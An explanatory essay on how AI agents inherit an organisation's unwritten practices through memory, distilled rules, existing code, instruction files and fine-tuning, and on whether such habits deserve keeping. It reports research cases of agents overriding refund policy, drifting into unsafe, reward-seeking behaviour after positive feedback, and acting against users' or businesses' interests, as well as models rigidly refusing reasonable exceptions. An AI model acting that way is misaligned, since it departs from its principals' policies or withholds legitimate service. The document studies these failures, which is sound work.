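# How AI agents take on an organisation's habits, and how their behaviour becomes what later plans depend on

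## Agents, routines and specifications: the background

An AI agent is a language model given instructions, tools and often a memory so that it can carry out tasks with several steps. Businesses give agents work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, paying refunds or maintaining software, and the agents take many of their cues from the decisions, records, documents and code those employees left behind. In this way, an agent can pick up habits that nobody chose or wrote down. Customers and colleagues then get used to those habits, and some start to plan around them, while other programs come to depend on them.

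In an invented example, a wholesaler's written policy requires a receipt for every refund. For years, its staff have approved most claims under $200 without one, leaving the receipt field on the refund form blank. The wholesaler then trains an agent to handle refund claims, using several years of those forms. The agent now also pays most claims under $200 without a receipt, although no manager decided that it should and the policy has not changed.

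The wholesaler is fictional, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has begun to offer agents that handle refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The Korean outlet Digital Today relays an account by Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, of a customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. This is evidence that agents can depart from policy, but not that staff habits cause them to, since an agent can do so without having copied anyone.

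### What an agent consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot look up an order, send money or keep anything from one call to the next. Other software, which engineers call the harness, has to do these things for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where to keep the state of the task, when to check the work and when to stop. The term is still new, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, offers its own account as a synthesis of current systems rather than a closed definition. For the refund case, it is enough to define the harness narrowly as the software around the model that gives it instructions and controls which tools it can call.

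The model gets its instructions mainly from the system prompt, a text that the harness supplies before the work begins. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that assembles this text from six parts: the agent's identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the computing environment, behavioural rules, and skills for particular domains. The harness then runs a loop. Suppose a customer of the wholesaler claims $140 for a damaged delivery. The harness sends the model the claim and the conversation so far. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool, such as a look-up of the customer's order. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When the conversation grows too long, the harness condenses it. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, in this case after the payment tool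 has sent the $140.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes several forms of memory: the model's current input, a scratchpad for notes on the task, and a long-term store in a database. The old refund forms could be kept in such a database, from which the harness would fetch similar cases for each new claim, or they could be used to train the model further.

The provider and the wholesaler each control some of these parts. The provider, which develops the model, controls how it is trained and when a new version comes out. The wholesaler writes the instructions, connects the tools and supplies the records. It also picks the model, a choice that *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts as part of the harness, but it has little control over what is inside the model. How much a business controls depends on what it buys. A company that writes its own harness controls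 nearly everything except the model. With Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, one provider supplies both the harness and the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the official documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

Some of an agent's habits therefore have nothing to do with the business that uses it. *MiniCorp* (2026) set up a firm of AI agents and looked for behaviour outside their defined roles. It excluded anything the model would do by default, because a model trained as an assistant brings habits of its own. The same test applies to the refund agent. If the model would have waived small receipts without seeing the wholesaler's forms, the waiver is the provider's doing. A provider can also alter an agent that the business has not changed. In *Agentic drift*, Yusuf Mirza, a consultant at IBM, lists updates to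 the underlying model among the causes of shifting agent behaviour, along with changes in training data and in business conditions.

The wholesaler's own means of control differ a good deal in strength. It could add a line to the system prompt telling the agent always to ask for a receipt, but the model might still follow the precedent in the forms. *What makes a harness a harness* calls politely instructing a model the weakest of controls. A harness can also restrict actions directly, through what *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes as policies and permission tiers. For example, the payment tool could reject every refund that lacked a receipt number, whatever the model produced. The wholesaler in the invented case used neither control.

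### Organisational routines

The clerks' handling of small claims is an organisational routine, a repeated pattern of action by several people in an organisation, often never written down. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Nelson and Winter (1982) built a theory of the firm on such patterns. They argued that firms "remember by doing". Formal records hold only part of a firm's knowledge of how to do things. The rest lies in each member knowing their own job, including how to respond to an incoming message. For example, a crane operator who sees a hand signal lowers the hook a little, and a refund clerk who sees a $140 claim from a familiar account approves it.

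Nobody in this picture needs to know anyone else's job or be able to describe the whole procedure. Much of the knowledge is tacit: the people who have it cannot fully put it into words, and skilled people make many choices without noticing. Once the work runs smoothly, a written procedure is useful mostly for finding out what went wrong when it stops. Nelson and Winter even allow, in a footnote, that a complex machine may embody something like tacit knowledge, since it gets the job done and nobody can explain how. The remark fits the refund agent well, although they were not thinking of language models.

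People must be willing to carry out a routine as well as know how, and Nelson and Winter explain this willingness by treating a routine as a truce. People in a firm want different things, and a routine settles for the time being how hard everyone works and which rules supervisors enforce. The terms are mostly unspoken and can differ from the official standard. In Nelson and Winter's example, the working day officially runs from 9:00 to 5:00, but little productive work gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Regular rule-breaking can be part of a routine, and colleagues expect it and allow for it, sometimes so much that a sudden return to the official standard would disrupt the work.

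Suppose the wholesaler's sales representatives have been telling small customers not to worry about receipts, and the finance department has budgeted for the losses. A clerk who suddenly began demanding receipts for $60 claims would be following the policy exactly, but would cause problems for both sales and finance.

Managers have only limited control over routines. Becker, Lazaric and colleagues (2005) argue in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* that a routine consists of what people actually do, not what managers want them to do. Managers can pick a template, push its adoption and set criteria for stopping a practice, but the routine can usually still evolve without them. The group also concedes that research had made slow progress in explaining how routines emerge and change, and that empirical work was relatively scarce. Nelson and Winter thought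 the theory applied most naturally to organisations that provide visibly the same goods or services over long periods, and less neatly to research laboratories and consulting firms. It therefore fits a refund desk well but may not fit an agent that does one-off research projects.

Much of this earlier work treated routines as a source of inertia. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, disputed this and distinguished two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the routine in principle, the general idea people have in mind when they describe or refer to it. The performative aspect is the routine in practice, the specific actions that specific people take at specific places and times. A routine needs both, because people could not recognise or repeat the pattern without the general idea, and nothing would happen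 unless they performed it.

The wholesaler's staff will give different accounts of how refunds work. A manager may say that a customer shows a receipt and gets paid, while a clerk may say that small claims just go through. Feldman and Pentland expected such differences because each participant's understanding of a routine depends on that person's role. The performances, which are the individual decisions, also vary. For example, a clerk pays a $140 claim on Tuesday and turns down a $90 claim on Thursday because the account is only a week old.

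The written policy is an artifact, a document about the routine, and belongs to neither aspect. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, complain that people keep confusing such documents with the routines themselves. Later work in their field brought documents and tools back in as things that help shape a routine, and the policy may well be why clerks still ask for receipts above $200.

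Small variations can add up. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines*, followed a hiring routine in a university housing department that changed over time while remaining the same routine. One mechanism she identified is repair, in which people adjust an action that has produced a bad result. The waiver could have started that way, when one clerk dealt with an angry customer who had lost a receipt.

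Records do not always show such adjustments. Feldman and colleagues describe Lucy Suchman's study of office workers who filed documents in triplicate, a procedure with seven clearly defined steps. The workers improvised, and part of their skill was making it look afterwards as if they had followed the steps in order. An agent that learns from an organisation's files learns from records like these. The wholesaler's clerks left the receipt field blank, so their habit is visible in the forms. If they had typed "seen" instead, the forms would have matched the policy, and the agent would have learned something different from them.

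It is less clear whether an agent can itself have routines. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that recurring patterns in agents' work resemble routines, because they repeat and coordinate work that depends on other work, but lack the human agency, memory and on-the-spot repair that keep human routines going. A clerk may start to ask questions when the same customer reports a third lost receipt in a month, but an agent will do so only if something in its model, instructions or records leads it to. This difference justifies a separate term, "learned baseline", for the regular behaviour an agent has acquired from an organisation's records, examples and corrections. In the refund case, the baseline is to pay most claims under $200 without a receipt.

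### Policy, practice, instructions and behaviour

The refund case contains four things that people easily run together when they talk about what an agent "does".

| | In the refund case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Every refund requires a receipt | Management, by rewriting the document |
| Actual practice | Staff waive the receipt in most cases under $200 | Staff, often gradually; management in part |
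| The agent's instructions | Settle claims in line with past cases; no mention of receipts | Whoever maintains the agent at the wholesaler |
| The agent's behaviour | It pays most claims under $200 without a receipt | Nobody directly; it depends on the model, instructions, records and tools together |

A specification states what a system is supposed to do, so that people can judge its behaviour against it. The wholesaler has two texts that could serve as one, its policy and the agent's instructions. An auditor who checked refunds against the policy would count every one made without a receipt as an error, but an engineer who checked the same refunds against the instructions would find nothing wrong, since the agent does settle claims in line with past cases. The wholesaler must decide which text counts before it can know whether its agent works correctly, and so far it has had no reason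 to do so.

Practice and behaviour also match less closely than the table suggests, although they agree in the aggregate. The clerk turned down the $90 claim because the account was new, but the refund form may have no field for reasons. The agent could therefore have learned the $200 threshold but not the caution about new accounts. A manager who looked only at the overall share of waived receipts would not see the difference.

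The case raises three questions. The first is how practice enters the agent, so that a blank field on a form turns into a decision about the next claim, and what gets lost on the way. The second is how others come to rely on the agent's behaviour. The sales representatives never read the policy or the instructions, but they have watched the agent pay small claims for a year and now promise customers that it will. Its behaviour has become a de facto specification, something people count on as if the wholesaler had promised it. The third is how hard the behaviour is to change. The wholesaler can correct a system prompt in a minute, but by then some of its customers no longer keep receipts, its budget assumes the losses, and its clerks have stopped handling refunds and, if Nelson and Winter are right about how firms remember, are forgetting how. At some point the cost of moving to a better arrangement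 may exceed what those who would have to move are willing to pay, a condition economists call lock-in.

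## How an agent picks up an organisation's habits

A business can identify an agent's learned baseline by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the business's records, examples and corrections, and seeing which behaviour appears only with them. This material can reach an agent through five channels, which differ in what the agent copies and how hard a habit is to remove.

| Channel | What the agent copies | How to remove a habit |
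|---|---|---|
| Retrieved past cases | How staff, or the agent itself, handled similar cases | Delete or correct the cases |
| Rules distilled from cases | A generalisation that a model drew from the cases | Delete the rule, later rules derived from it, and the cases handled under it |
| Existing code and documents | Patterns in the files around the new work | Rewrite the files, or state a rule that overrides them |
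| Instruction files | Practices that somebody wrote down | Edit the file |
| Fine-tuning on company records | Regularities across many records, held in the model's parameters | Train the model again, or go back to the earlier version |

A business that uses several channels at once may have to remove the same habit from each of them.

### Past cases and the retrieval loop

Many agents keep a memory of finished tasks and consult it when a new one comes in. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe such a memory as a list of pairs (q, e), where q is a task and e is what the agent did about it. Each new task goes through four steps:

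1. The harness compares the new task with the stored ones. It typically turns each task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how closely the lists match.
2. It fetches the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is a small number such as four.
3. The model receives the new task together with these pairs, which serve as worked examples, and produces a response.
4. The harness applies a storage rule, which either adds the new task and response to the memory or discards them.

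Once a response is in the memory, the harness can fetch it for the next similar task. On an agent's first day, the memory may hold only cases that staff handled. If the harness stores everything, the agent's own responses will eventually outnumber those cases, and the agent will be learning the staff's practice mostly from its own earlier responses.

Xiong and colleagues tested this loop on three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One agent answered clinicians' questions by writing code to search hospital records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified types of attack in network traffic. The agents started with 100, 180 and 100 stored cases, and the researchers ran each one under four storage rules. The fixed rule added nothing to the memory, and another rule stored every response. Under the coarse rule, a language model judged which responses to keep. The strict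 rule kept only responses that agreed sufficiently with a known correct answer, a check that stood in for a human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

| Storage rule | Health records | Driving | Attack detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
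| Coarse selection | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict selection | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new, and the gap was clear on health records and driving. Agents that were strict about what they stored did best on all three tasks, though their lead on attack detection was small.

The researchers trace these results to a pattern they call experience-following, in which an agent whose new task closely resembles a fetched one tends to produce output that resembles the fetched output. They found it in all three agents, and when they swapped in the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone does not prove copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which they gave the driving agent the same fetched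 cases but replaced the recorded responses with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately, which shows that errors in the examples had been causing errors in new work.

Under the store-everything and coarse rules, the gap between the ordinary agent and the one with corrected examples widened over time. The agent's mistakes went into the memory, came back as examples and led to further mistakes, a process Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. Strict selection reversed the trend, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the ordinary agent overtook the version with corrected examples. In another test, the researchers put errors into the driving agent's starting memory and added nothing afterwards, and its performance still fell within 500 tasks. Of these tests, this one most resembles a business starting an agent on flawed files.

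Their remedy combines selective storage with deletion. One deletion rule removes a case if the harness has seldom fetched it during a set period. Another waits until the harness has fetched a case more than n times, then removes it if the work it led to was poor on average. The combined method applies both. (The published formula multiplies the two tests, which would delete only cases that fail both, but the description and the resulting memory sizes fit a method that deletes cases failing either.)

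With strict checking, combined deletion raised accuracy on health records from about 38.9% to 42.88% and cut the memory from 1,012 cases to 248. On driving, it cut the memory from 1,178 cases to 323, but success fell by about one percentage point. When the researchers used the coarse judge to delete cases by the quality of past results, attack detection fell from 60.67% to 53.08%. They suggest that such a judge sometimes throws out useful cases.

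The remedy depends on someone knowing which outputs are right. A reviewer inside the organisation may share the habit and approve every case that follows it. Deletion would then probably not remove the habit, because the harness would fetch those cases often and the reviewer would score them well.

### Rules distilled from past cases

Records of past work are long, so many systems have a model condense them into rules, summaries or reusable procedures. The model has to judge which details mattered, and it can leave out a condition that the original success depended on.

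An agent can also pick up a rule that nobody wrote down. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer service agent with a memory through 100 rounds, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings, so a single case was enough to change its behaviour, at least with the one model in this simulation.

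Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories set in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. When given these histories, seven models acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases. They never did so without the histories. Telling the models to treat the memories as reference only and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcuts attractive, so the figures measure how readily models pick up such rules, but not how often this happens at work. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this problem, with memories that mix correct and misleading entries. In one of its examples, positive feedback from a user leads a medical agent to record that caffeine relieves headaches.

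A bad rule may come back after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent that books freight has a faulty rule that parcels to Norway need no customs form. It books dozens of parcels without one and records each booking as complete. Someone then deletes the rule, but the records remain. The next time a model summarises them, it finds dozens of completed bookings to Norway with no form and writes the same rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this cycle error reproduction.

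In their notation, an agent that receives task k already holds the records

Mₖ = {(τⱼ, eⱼ, yⱼ) : j < k},

where τ is a task, e the sequence of actions and observations that followed, and y the outcome. A summarising step φ takes a selection H of these records and produces a rule, s = φ(H). A separate store Sₖ holds the rules that the system has kept. For the new task, the harness retrieves a context Cₖ from Mₖ and Sₖ together, and the agent acts on the task and that context. Error reproduction follows the path

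s (old rule) → e (actions) → H (selected records) → s′ (new rule).

Deleting the old rule removes it from Sₖ, but the records in Mₖ stay unchanged, as do any rules the system has already derived from them.

The proposed remedy, anti-persistence, keeps the records but never stores a rule. For each task, the agent either uses similar records directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them. This guidance can be action patterns or a plan drawn from successes, or warnings drawn from failures. The system chooses among these options mainly by how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for those that need an extra model call. It discards the guidance when the task ends, so Sₖ stays empty.

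Wang and colleagues compared this design with several others, using three models on three standard sets of simulated tasks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each system went through ten rounds of memory updates before they tested it on new tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. ReAct is an agent without a memory of past tasks, and Reflexion is an established method in which an agent writes reflections on its own attempts. The table leaves out two other systems, ExpeL and AutoRefine, neither of which scored highest in any setting.

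| Model and tasks | ReAct | Reflexion | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Anti-persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chores | 29.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, science | 9.4 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, chores | 70.4 | 87.3 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
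| Qwen, science | 27.2 | 33.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, chores | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma, shopping | 43.3 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, science | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-persistence scored highest in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9%, against 53.5% for records only, 49.0% for rules only and 49.3% for both together. With the Gemma model, however, storing records and rules together did best on the science tasks, and Reflexion was slightly ahead on the chores. When the researchers let their own system keep its guidance for later tasks, success fell in all four settings they tried. On the chores, Llama's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

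Stored rules could lower performance for reasons other than reproducing errors, and the evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules is only an association. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded noticeably less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, a rule was more likely to be flagged when the records behind it came from work done under another flagged rule. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they may use particular rules and fail for reasons unrelated to those rules. Wang and colleagues also report the rates without giving the number of rules in each group.

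A separate trial on 30 tasks measured only the immediate effect of a rule. The agent completed 40% of the tasks with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with faulty ones, so it completed about one fewer task with faulty rules than with none.

Anti-persistence does not fully stop temporary guidance from influencing later behaviour either, because the guidance still affects actions that then enter the records. Another option is to check rules before storing them. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule, the rules-only agent's success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

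### Existing code and documents

An agent can also copy old work without a memory system, because it reads the surrounding files before adding to them. Most of the evidence comes from software, where the files are easy to inspect.

A team at OpenAI saw this copying in a product for which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote all the code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes how the team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had about a million lines in it five months later. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, and the team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Codex reproduced patterns it found in the repository, including "uneven or suboptimal ones", and over time the code drifted.

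At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' code, but the agents produced it too fast for that to work. The team then wrote a set of "golden principles" into the repository, such as using shared packages instead of writing new helper functions. Background agents now regularly scan the code for departures from these principles and propose corrections. Lopopolo says that a person can review most of the corrections in under a minute, and that bad patterns no longer spread for days or weeks before anyone catches them.

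This is a company's account of its own product, and Lopopolo does not count the copied patterns or compare the project with a similar one. The agent was also copying mainly its own work, whereas agents at a firm with twenty years of human-written code would have much more to copy from the start.

Flaws that agents introduce can stay in a codebase long enough to become examples for later work. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers about 302,600 changes that showed signs of five AI coding assistants, across 6,299 public repositories. The researchers ran automated checks on the code before and after each change and attributed 484,366 new issues to the assistants. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track to the latest version of the code, 105,364 (22.7%)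 were still present.

Issues more than nine months old had a survival rate of 22.8%, close to the 21.3% for those less than three months old, with some variation in between. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness and security issues than they fixed.

The figures are approximate because the automated method classified survival correctly in about 85% of the 99 issues checked by hand. The analysis covers changes made with AI, so readers cannot tell from the 22.7% whether these issues last longer than those that human programmers introduce. Liu and colleagues also did not trace whether later agents copied the surviving flaws.

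A team may not notice such copying if it only checks whether the software works. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built six pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how cleanly they were written. The coding agent Claude Code passed about the same share of hidden tests on both versions (91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code), but on the cleaner code it processed 7% to 8% less text and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Both researchers work for SonarSource and measured cleanliness with the company's own analysis tool.

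SlopCodeBench tests agents by having them repeatedly extend their own code as the requirements change. The agents' code became wordier and less structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable code that people maintained.

### Instruction files

Some habits reach an agent because somebody writes them down for it. Software projects do this in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 of these files, of which 69.9% covered implementation details and 62.3% gave build and run commands. Only 14.5% dealt with security, so in most projects the team's security habits would have to reach the agent some other way.

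Agents often receive corrections this way. When an engineer on the OpenAI project objects to something in a review, the team adds the point to the documentation or builds it into an automatic check. Software can also look for unwritten habits. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's conventions from its source code and, where necessary, from its change history. A recurring pattern may belong to a single component, however, and recording it as a rule for the whole project would impose one group's habit on everyone.

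Removing a habit from an instruction file is quick, but agents do not follow these files uniformly. Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of such files from 268 repositories, and 6,541 changes that agents had made under them. They turned individual instructions into small programs that checked whether a change complied. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. Compliance also differed by type of instruction and by agent.

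Lopopolo's team tried putting all its guidance into one big file, but the file crowded out the task and quickly went out of date, and the agent couldn't tell which rules still held. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and set up an agent to look for documents that no longer match the code. Codex couldn't see anything the team had agreed only in chat messages, or knew but hadn't written down, until someone put it in the repository.

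### Fine-tuning on company records

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, such as several years of a company's decisions. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make responses like those in the examples more likely. Deleting a record later does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The nearest evidence on how well further training can undo such changes comes from Shao and colleagues, who studied models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves. The models became less safe, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. Training eroded safety gradually, over as many as 200 steps, whereas memory had changed the service agent abruptly. The researchers then gave one small model additional safety training, which raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below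 its original level. These models learned from coding exercises, not a company's files, so the result is only weak evidence that retraining may leave part of a habit in place. A company that has kept the earlier version of its model can go back to it, but would lose anything useful the model has learned since.

### When local custom gives way to general training

A model's general training gives it strong habits, which could override what it finds in a company's files. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Voria and colleagues cite research in which agents' contributions needed substantial revision to meet a project's conventions. They also cite Hora and Robbes, who found that 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks (stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of those by others.

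Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested whether coding agents follow their own habits or the existing code when the two conflict. They picked six small programming choices with two equally workable answers, such as whether to send an identifier as a number or as text. They asked four agents, two running Claude models and two running OpenAI models, to add a feature to a small web application. With no relevant examples in the application, the agents made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers supplied six existing files that all did the opposite, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs.

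In those runs, the task description included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code. Such instructions are common in software projects, but an agent without one might copy less.

Mixed precedents had a weaker effect. Zhu and colleagues changed the pattern in some or all of the three files closest to the new feature, while three files for a related part of the application kept the old one. The agents adopted the changed pattern in 21% of runs when one close file had changed, 49% when two had and 96% when all three had. When the researchers changed all three of the more distant files and left the close ones alone, the agents followed the distant files in only 4% of runs. In 45 runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced conflicting identifier formats, the distant files were always in view and the model explicitly discussed the conflict in 22, so the agents had not simply overlooked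 these files.

The position of an example could matter more than the number of examples. In one setting, Sonnet followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never followed two examples in the other nearby files. If the same is true of other kinds of work, an agent in one department may pick up that department's habits and ignore those of a neighbouring department, even when it can see both.

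Agents also kept to their general habits more on some choices than on others. When choosing whether to wrap a response in an additional layer of data, the two Claude agents added the wrapper in only 8 and 9 of 15 runs, even when all three nearby files used it. In one of four real open-source projects, Sonnet never added it in 30 runs, although the surrounding code always did. When choosing how to report errors, however, all four agents followed the nearby code in all 945 successful runs that the researchers could classify.

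These are all minor choices that the agent can see in a neighbouring file. Agents may fall back on their general habits when a convention isn't visible there, such as how much testing a team considers enough. That would help explain why people complain that agents ignore a project's customs despite these results, although Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

An explicit rule overrode both influences. Even when all the existing code went against the desired choice, agents made that choice in 59 of 60 runs if a written instruction named it and said it took precedence over existing practice. They did so in only 38 runs when given a code example of the same choice that didn't state a priority. In the open-source projects, adding such a rule to the instruction file raised success from none of 120 runs to 117. Voria and colleagues found that agents followed instructions much less consistently in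 everyday projects, perhaps because ordinary instruction files contain many rules and seldom say whether to follow the rule or the existing code when they conflict.

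## Whether an inherited habit deserves to be kept

An explicit rule can override much of what an agent copies from old files, so a business that discovers an inherited habit has to decide whether to keep it. Its records show only what its people have done, not whether the organisation would endorse it on reflection. An organisation endorses a practice on reflection if the people with authority over the matter would keep it after learning how it works, what its drawbacks are and who bears them. Many practices and written policies have never been examined this way.

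The wholesaler's managers might find that checking receipts for small claims costs more in staff time than false claims would, and decide to keep the waiver. Or they might find that a handful of customers account for most of the lost receipts, and end it. Until they decide, the agent would behave the same way in both cases, because the forms contain no information that distinguishes them.

### The argument for keeping habits

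The argument for letting an agent follow established practice has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Written procedures leave out much of what experienced staff know.
2. What staff do reflects part of that knowledge, including good reasons for exceptions.
3. An agent that followed only the written procedures would therefore mishandle cases that staff handle well.
4. So an agent should keep to established practice unless someone has shown that the practice is bad.

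Written procedures often leave out details that people need to do the work. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. The rule typically doesn't explain where to find the manager's ID or which system should receive the request. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, point to Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who diagnosed faults partly by swapping stories about breakdowns that the official documentation did not cover.

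*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in specialised software projects. A coding agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it all the existing code that the solution depended on raised this to only roughly 23%, and summaries of the project's domain knowledge added little more. In one failed task, the agent set up a component but did not register it with a shared directory where other parts of the project would look for it. No document mentioned this convention. The code ran without errors, and the agent never looked for the missing information.

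Jiang and colleagues uncover a codebase's conventions by having an agent rewrite existing functions and compare its results with the originals. The method outperformed the best competing one by 16.7% in relative terms. But it treats the existing code as correct, so the agent could learn an old mistake as readily as a useful convention.

The evidence that agents mishandle exceptions when given only the policy comes from DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They gave 303 people and 13 language models ten scenarios, each with a rule and six versions of a case that broke it. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (72.7%) would have processed the return, but the models refused in the vast majority of runs. People also took the size of the violation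 into account. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused regardless of distance.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less rigid. The participants were members of the public, and what they find reasonable may differ from what a company would endorse.

The conclusion resembles a principle that the English writer G. K. Chesterton set out in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton replies that the reformer must first find out what the fence was for. Once the reformer has done so, the principle gives no further reason to keep the fence.

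Chesterton also assumed that somebody had put the fence there for a reason. Organisational habits can form without such a reason, as when a clerk placates an angry customer and colleagues start doing the same. The principle also applies to the receipt requirement, which the clerks may have stopped enforcing without knowing its purpose. It therefore gives the wholesaler a reason to investigate both the practice and the policy, but no reason to prefer the practice.

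An agent can also copy a practice without acquiring all the knowledge it contains. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about how much tacit knowledge a machine can hold. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Collins and Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that comes from conversation in small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently access those conversations. Budding argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a narrower, technical sense.

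The wholesaler has a simpler version of the problem, since its agent may have missed the clerks' caution about new accounts. The argument therefore supports the clerks' practice better than it supports the agent's imitation of it.

### The argument against

The opposing argument concerns how practices come to seem normal:

1. Staff depart from a standard, and nobody notices any harm.
2. Colleagues take the absence of harm as evidence of safety, and the departure becomes the working standard.
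3. Absence of harm is weak evidence when harm is rare, slow to appear or falls on people the organisation does not hear from.
4. An agent that learns from records copies the working standard, whatever its merits.
5. So the age and frequency of a practice do not by themselves justify an agent in continuing it.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process in the first two steps the normalisation of deviance. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and O-rings had also been damaged on earlier flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of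 flying. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers had added heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttles kept returning, the repairs seemed to work. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct.

On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. According to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, by the physicist and Commission member Richard Feynman, officials claimed a safety factor of three because tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a warning and not evidence of a safety margin.

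He found that the rules for the main engines had loosened in the same way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the limit for the blades became 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which the earliest known crack had appeared. NASA then counted a blade as failed only if it had broken completely.

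Parts of this apply to agents. Each accepted flight became an argument for accepting the next, much as an approved case in an agent's memory becomes an example for the next case. Missing information also mattered. The Presidential Commission found that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that the contractor had initially advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. An agent that receives past approvals without the objections to them is similarly uninformed.

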